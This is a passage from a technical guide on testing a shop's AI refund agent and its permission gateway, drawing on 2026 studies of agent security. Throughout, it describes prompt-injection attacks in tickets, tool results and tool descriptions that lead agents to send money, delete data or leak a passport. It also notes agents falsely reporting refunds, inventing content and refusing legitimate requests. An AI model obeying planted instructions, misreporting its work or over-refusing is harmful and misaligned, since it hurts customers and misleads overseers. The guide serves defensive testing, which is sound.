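| Wrong condition: the batch rule lacks the $100 cap | Finds it if someone asks about the cap | Find it only with a refund above $100 on a recalled order |
| Missing rule: nothing forbids a refund of minus $20 | Finds it if someone asks about negative amounts | Find it if someone tries one |
| Bad mapping: the connector doesn't convert dollars to cents | Misses it | Find it with a raw $80 refund on a $60 order |
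| Unchecked route: a web-request tool can reach the payment service with the shop's key | Misses it | Miss it unless a test uses that tool |

The solver's advantage over tests is clearest when a rule has the wrong condition. The shop already has a test that tries to refund $150 on a $200 order, but that order isn't in a recalled batch, so the test still passes after someone adds the faulty rule. The solver covers recalled orders even if nobody thought to test them.

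Both methods can find a missing rule only if someone thinks of the problem. The batch rule also leaves out the limit on total refunds. With the new `forbid` rule, the solver correctly reports that no single refund can exceed $100, but the policy would still let the agent refund a recalled $90 kettle twice. Only the separate check in the payment records system would stop the second refund. Comparing two versions doesn't help if both lack the same rule, because the tool will report them as equivalent.

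A bad mapping can make a valid proof useless. If the connector passes on dollars as if they were cents, the solver still proves that *a* is at most 10000, but that now means $10,000. Millstone and colleagues say that Cedar Analysis needs a schema that accurately represents what the connector does. Their prototype has no such schema, so they didn't run the analysis on it. They add that the analysis would not cover the removal of fields from responses, or whether the rules express what the organisation wants.

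The analysis also assumes that the data fits the schema and that every record the policy refers to exists. If a database change removes the `disputed` field, a proof that the agent can't refund disputed orders no longer applies.

Data can fit the schema and still be false. If an employee enters $600 as the price of a $60 kettle, the policy permits a $100 refund on it. The solver can prove that no permitted refund takes the stored total above the order's price, but this protects the shop only if the stored total is right. Tests with a known database can also miss such errors, so the shop should compare its order records with the payments it received.

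An unchecked route is the hardest of the four faults to find, because neither the formula nor the calls to `issue_refund` involve the web-request tool. The guarantee Palumbo and colleagues give for FORGE likewise holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action. The shop could test for such a route by giving the agent's host a scripted web request addressed to the payment stand-in. The test would fail if the stand-in received the request. The shop would need a similar test for every other tool or program that might reach the payment service.

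## Testing the agent and its permissions together

Solvers and scripted calls can establish that the shop's gateway refuses a $600 refund on a $60 order. They can't show what the real model does after the refusal. It might refund the correct $60, retry until it runs out of steps, or tell the customer that $600 is on its way. To find out, the shop has to run the model, host, gateway and policy together on whole tickets. These runs address three questions:

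- Does the agent still do its job under the policy?
- How often does it propose calls that the policy forbids?
- Does harm get through calls that the policy permits?

One score isn't enough to answer all three questions. An agent can avoid proposing forbidden calls by ignoring every ticket. If it instead proposes a forbidden refund on every ticket, it may still cause no loss, because the gateway blocks the refunds.

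### What to record in each run

The agent's final reply is weak evidence, because a model can report a refund that never happened. The shop should record six things for each call. Here they are for a ticket that contains the planted line about order 913:

| Record | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Broken kettle, order 882; the right outcome is one $60 refund | Judging whether the agent did its job |
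| Call | `issue_refund` | Finding tools that no run used |
| Arguments | Order 913, $240 | Telling a forbidden refund from a proper one |
| Identity | Support agent, on a ticket from customer 17 | Checking whose limits applied |
| Decision | Deny; no `permit` rule matched | Counting correct and false denials |
| Change in the backend | No payment | Detecting harm, whatever the decision was |

Testers should write down the correct outcome before the run, so that the agent's answer can't influence it. They should also record the versions of the model, prompt and policy, because a result holds only for that combination.

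*NOMOS* (2026), which tested rules compiled from written policies, shows why tests should check the backend. On the Slack tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark, the benchmark's own flag counted 10.5% of attacks on a Llama model as successful with the rules in force, but no malicious call had changed anything in those cases. The flag can count a call that the agent attempted and the gate refused, or an attack whose only goal was to put certain text in the answer. It also failed to count real harm, including deletions that an attacker had ordered in nine runs. In another run, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named. The written policy did not forbid this.

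Some test runs are inconclusive. *Jev-Guard* (2026) records a case as unknown when its checker can't handle it, and does not count timeouts as safe behaviour. If the support agent crashes before it reaches the refund, the shop shouldn't count that run as a success for the policy.

It can also be hard to tell whether an attack caused a particular call. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) generally labels a call malicious only if it serves the attacker's goal, comes after the agent has read the planted text, and does not occur with the same arguments when the task runs without the attack. The shop should therefore also run a clean version of each attacked ticket.

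These tests need a separate environment. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* warns that an agent under attack in production will actually send the email it was told to send. It recommends giving test agents separate credentials, memory and tool endpoints.

### Which permissions the tests exercised

In May 2026, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, proposed a way to find permissions that whole-system tests never touch. They draw a system as a graph, with links for the tools each agent may use, the tools it must not use, and the agents it may hand work to. Their four criteria are:

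- **Agent coverage:** the tests observe every agent that the starting agent can reach, directly or through others.
- **Allowed-tool coverage:** every agent calls every tool it may use.
- **Restricted-tool coverage:** for every tool an agent must not use, the record contains explicit evidence of the restriction, such as a refusal or an attempted call.
- **Delegation coverage:** every permitted handover takes place.

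Each score is the number of agents or links with such evidence, divided by the total. A restriction does not count as tested just because the agent never made the restricted call, since the test may not have given the agent a reason to make it.

Suppose the shop moves `send_email` to a separate email agent, leaves the other three tools with the support agent, and forbids every other link between an agent and a tool. The tests then have to cover 11 items: two agents, four allowed links, four restricted links and one handover. A ticket covers the restriction on `issue_refund` only if the email agent tries to call that tool.

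Kahani and Bagherzadeh extracted 403 such items from ten systems. For each tool or delegation link, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a user request meant to make the agents use it. The model had up to five attempts, with feedback on what the agents had done. Stand-in tools recorded the calls.

| Kind of link | Exercised, according to the abstract | Exercised, according to the detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed tool | 54 of 75 | 45 of 65 |
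| Delegation | 36 of 48 | 31 of 41 |
| Restricted tool (forbidden call attempted) | 23 of 248 | 23 of 248 |

The two sets of figures conflict, and only the detailed results fit the total of 403. In both sets, the tests exercised roughly 70% of allowed-tool links and 75% of delegation links. Many of the links they missed involved agents two handovers away or specialists with overlapping jobs.

The 23 violations, spread across six of the ten systems, were attempts by the model, and the stand-in tools refused them all. The model never attempted to use the other 225 restricted links, so by the paper's rule those restrictions remain untested. Each test also ran only once, with a small model. The shop can test such restrictions with scripted calls, which don't depend on a model attempting a violation.

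Even full coverage would leave a lot untested. A $60 refund and a $600 refund exercise the same link between the support agent and `issue_refund`, so the measure ignores limits on arguments. Coverage also doesn't show whether the agent's answers are right. When Kahani and Bagherzadeh made a tool return garbled data, the agent sometimes invented plausible content from it, and the test still passed.

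### Holes in generated tests

A model can write hundreds of test conversations from a policy document, but they may all miss the same rule. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) had a model extract 30 requirements from an airline's policy and write three scenarios for each. Yadav then introduced seven defects into the airline's agent, one at a time. A suite detected a defect if the agent's pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. The 90 generated scenarios detected one defect, and 50 hand-written tasks detected none.

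One defect deleted the airline's 24-hour cancellation rule. No generated scenario covered that rule, so repeating the runs would not have exposed the deletion by testing the rule.

Another defect removed the tool for cancelling reservations. Eight scenarios that used the tool had passed before the change, and all eight then failed. If *b* such scenarios pass in a suite of *N*, losing them all lowers the pass rate by *b*/*N*. Here that is 8/90, or 8.9 points, so these failures could not reach the 10-point threshold by themselves. On the hand-written tasks, the missing tool broke three tasks, but the number of passes rose from 25 to 27 because chance changes in other tasks outweighed those losses.

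Scoring each requirement separately solves this problem. On the 12 scenarios that used the cancellation tool, the pass rate fell by 67 points, a drop too large to miss. The shop should likewise report separate results for refunds, emails and order lookups, and list every rule that no ticket tests. It can also afford to repeat the runs, since Yadav's 1,120 airline conversations cost $3.17 to simulate and judge.

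Generated cases can also expose a hole in the policy itself. Microsoft's open-source tool ASSERT starts from a written requirement. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes four stages:

1. A model turns the requirement into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which people can edit.
2. ASSERT generates conversations that vary the task, the user and the available tools.
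3. It runs the agent on them and records every tool call.
4. A judging model scores each record and cites the action behind its verdict.

In August 2026, Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* applied ASSERT to a demonstration agent for bank support. The agent was required to have verified authorisation before reading or changing any record with a sensitive risk tier. It already had a well-tested check in ordinary code, but only for deposit accounts. The services for loans, brokerage and client records were added later and did not call the check. On 72 test prompts, the agent broke this requirement 8% of the time. A stronger prompt reduced that to 6%, and a shared Rego rule reduced it to zero.

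The bank's rule ran under the Agent Control Specification (ACS), Microsoft's standard for when an agent's host consults a policy. ACS defines eight points for doing so, including before and after each tool call, and four possible answers: allow, warn, deny and escalate. Because the rule checks the risk tier instead of the service, it also covers new services that report a tier. But the published rule treats a record with no risk tier as "standard", so a service that omits the field would reopen the gap.

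Judging models agreed with human reviewers on about 80% to 90% of ASSERT's cases, while the reviewers agreed with one another on about 90%. Microsoft warns that generated conversations can miss failures that appear only in real use, and that the results are not a compliance certification. The shop can use software to compare refunds with the payment record, so it needs a judging model only for the wording of emails.

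### What AgentDojo measures

AgentDojo tests agents in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office workspace environments. It has 97 ordinary user tasks, which it combines with attackers' goals to make 949 attacked cases, as *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes. In a typical case, text planted in a tool result tells the agent to send money to a new account. *SecOPD* (2026) defines the benchmark's three measures:

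- **Utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the same share with the planted text present.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, so a high score on one measure does not indicate how the agent scores on the others.

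AgentDojo's standard attack rarely works on many newer models, even without a defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) reports that it succeeded 0.3% of the time against an unprotected Claude Haiku 4.5. With any policy added to that model, the attack's success rate would also be close to zero, whether or not the policy worked. Progent's reduction in attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% was measurable only because GPT-4o was much easier to fool.

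A test can also show no successful attacks because the agent did not act. *Render Before Reading* (2026) recorded no successful attacks on Haiku under its default prompt, but the agent often put off payments whose details were incomplete. To test the policy separately from the model, *Sapien* (2026) replays the attacker's calls directly against the policy. It then has another agent search for a harmful sequence of calls that the policy would permit. The shop can test its refund policy in the same way.

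Results on a fixed set of attacks don't bound the success rate of new ones, because the rule of three doesn't hold when an attacker chooses the tickets. Ma and colleagues measured the difference between fixed and rewritten attacks by having a model rewrite the planted text over six rounds, telling it only whether each version had worked. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o mini.

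| Defence | Standard attack | Rewritten attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter look for planted instructions in what the agent reads, and DRIFT relies partly on a model's judgement. Progent enforces its rules in code, and rewriting the attacks did not raise their success rate against it. This result supports the case for checks outside the model, but it covers only the attacks this procedure found.

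The success of an attack can also depend heavily on where the text is planted. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) planted identical text in either a tool's result or its description. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through results and 74.6% through descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% through results and 6.8% through descriptions. Moving the text reversed which model looked safer in 35 of 78 pairs. The shop should therefore plant instructions in tickets and delivery notes, and in the descriptions of any tools that outsiders supply.

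Willison (2026) writes that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed at prompt injection after 6,000 attempts have failed, and advises against deploying a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. Old attacks are still useful for checking that an update hasn't reintroduced a known vulnerability. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents RAMPART, a framework that turns attacks found by testers into tests that run after each change.

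### Measuring false denials

A policy that stops attacks can also stop much of an agent's useful work. In *CT0* (2026), one guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 of 64, but also cut completed ordinary tasks from 23 to 13 of 32. With another guard, only 2 attacks succeeded and the agent still completed 22 tasks, so the larger loss was avoidable.

The false-denial rate is the number of legitimate calls the policy refuses divided by the number of legitimate calls it checks. Suppose a test contains 400 legitimate refund calls and 600 attacks, and the gateway wrongly refuses 20 refunds. The rate is 20/400, or 5%. Dividing by all 1,000 calls would give 2% and make the policy look better only because the test also contained attacks.

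Small samples leave a wide range of possible rates. This table assumes that the tickets are independent and resemble the ones the agent will receive:

| False denials | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 2% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| 6 in 300 | 2% | 0.7% to 4.3% |
| 60 in 3,000 | 2% | 1.5% to 2.6% |

The Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement trial had only five tasks that should have passed without intervention. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tested a gateway on 20 pairs of AgentDojo banking tasks and attacks per condition. The gateway blocked all seven calls that served an attacker, but it also refused one legitimate first-time payment, which cut task completion without attacks from 100% to 80%. A sample that small can't give a reliable estimate of how often legitimate work would be refused in practice.

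Tests with only one request miss some false denials. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026), each session contained two user requests. When the policy stayed fixed after the first request, the agent completed the second in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when each request got its own policy. The shop's tests should include customers who write back about another order.

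Someone with authority over refunds should judge each test ticket without seeing the gateway's decision. The test should separately count claims that staff would pay but the cap rules out, such as one for a broken $110 kettle. Those refusals show how often the cap blocks valid claims, while a refused $60 refund on a $60 order suggests a bug.

The shop should also send the correct calls straight to the gateway, because the model may never propose some of them. It should then measure results by whole ticket, since the agent may recover from a refusal or give up after it. The prompt can also cause lost work. In Microsoft's bank demonstration, a stricter prompt stopped the agent giving in to pressure from unauthorised users in 120 test cases, but the agent mishandled 47% of legitimate requests. With a classifier at the tool boundary, every violation was also stopped and the agent mishandled 27%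 of legitimate requests, the same as before the change.

### Observing before enforcing

Real customers will send tickets that the shop didn't think to test. In observe-only mode, the gateway evaluates the policy on every real call and records its decision, but does not block anything. A host that uses ACS could do this by letting the call continue after a "warn" answer.

For an agent that already issues refunds with a broad credential, this mode adds no new danger but removes none either. A new agent shouldn't start that way. The shop can let the agent propose refunds while staff make every payment, then compare the gateway's decisions with theirs:

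| | Staff pay | Staff refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Gateway would permit** | Agreement | Possible missing rule, or a claim only a person can judge |
| **Gateway would deny** | Possible false denial | Agreement |

At 1,000 tickets a day, a week of observation covers far more cases than the shop could write by hand. It can reveal legitimate requests that the policy refuses, fields that exist in the test database but not in the live one, and tools that no rule covers. It also shows how much delay the check adds.

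Running the gateway in log-only mode can't show how the agent responds to a refusal, because the agent never receives one. Everything after the first call that the gateway would have blocked may also differ from what would happen under enforcement. For instance, if a refund that the policy would have stopped goes through, the stored total rises and affects the gateway's decisions on later refunds. A week with few flagged calls is also weak evidence about attacks that nobody has tried yet, and calls that bypass the gateway don't appear in its log.

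The shop should therefore begin enforcement with a small share of tickets and watch how many customers get no resolution. For later policy changes, it can keep enforcing the old policy while the gateway also evaluates the new one. That gives the same comparison without a period when nothing is blocked.

### Release checklist for the refund agent

Developers tend to adjust a prompt until it passes the tests they can see, so the shop should hide some of its test tickets from them. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, Rehan (2026) had one model write tests from a specification and another revise the agent's prompt until it passed the visible ones. Successful prompts passed 97% of the hidden tests on average, but only 78% after the specification changed. Rehan recommends running each test 10 to 50 times in production use, and planting unique marker values in test data so that software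 can search for leaks.

The shop should set its acceptable rates before it sees any results. A failed scripted test should block the release, because the shop then knows of a way around a limit. Accepting a false-denial rate of 2% is a business decision that depends on whether staff can handle the extra tickets. The figures below are examples of results the shop might accept.

| Result | Claim it supports | Repeat after a change to |
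|---|---|---|
| The solver finds no permitted agent refund above $100 | The written policy never permits one, if the connector supplies correct data | Policy or schema |
| Every scripted call gets the right decision, and the payment stand-in receives only permitted refunds | The gateway enforces the limits for each class of call tested | Policy, connector, gateway or database |
| Scripted attempts to reach the payment service directly all fail | Those particular routes are closed | Tools, network or credentials |
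| The gateway refuses refunds when the decision point or order database is down | Those outages don't give the agent the shop's full refund authority | Gateway or database |
| The record shows a call for every allowed tool and an explicit refusal for every restriction | The tests exercised each permission and restriction at least once | Tools, agents or policy |
| The agent issues no wrong refund on 300 ordinary tickets | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of similar tickets lead to a wrong refund | Model, prompt, tools or policy |
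| The gateway refuses 6 of 300 legitimate refunds | The false-denial rate for similar refunds is probably between 0.7% and 4.3% | Policy, connector or kinds of ticket |
| Planted instructions, rewritten after each failure, cause no harmful change in the backend | The agent and gateway withstood these attacks; the result gives no rate for new ones | Model, prompt, tools or policy |
| Marker values in staff notes never reach the model's context or an email | The gateway removed those notes in the runs tested | Connector, database or tools |
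| Staff can explain every disagreement from two weeks of observation | The policy suits the tickets that arrived in those two weeks | Policy, products or kinds of ticket |
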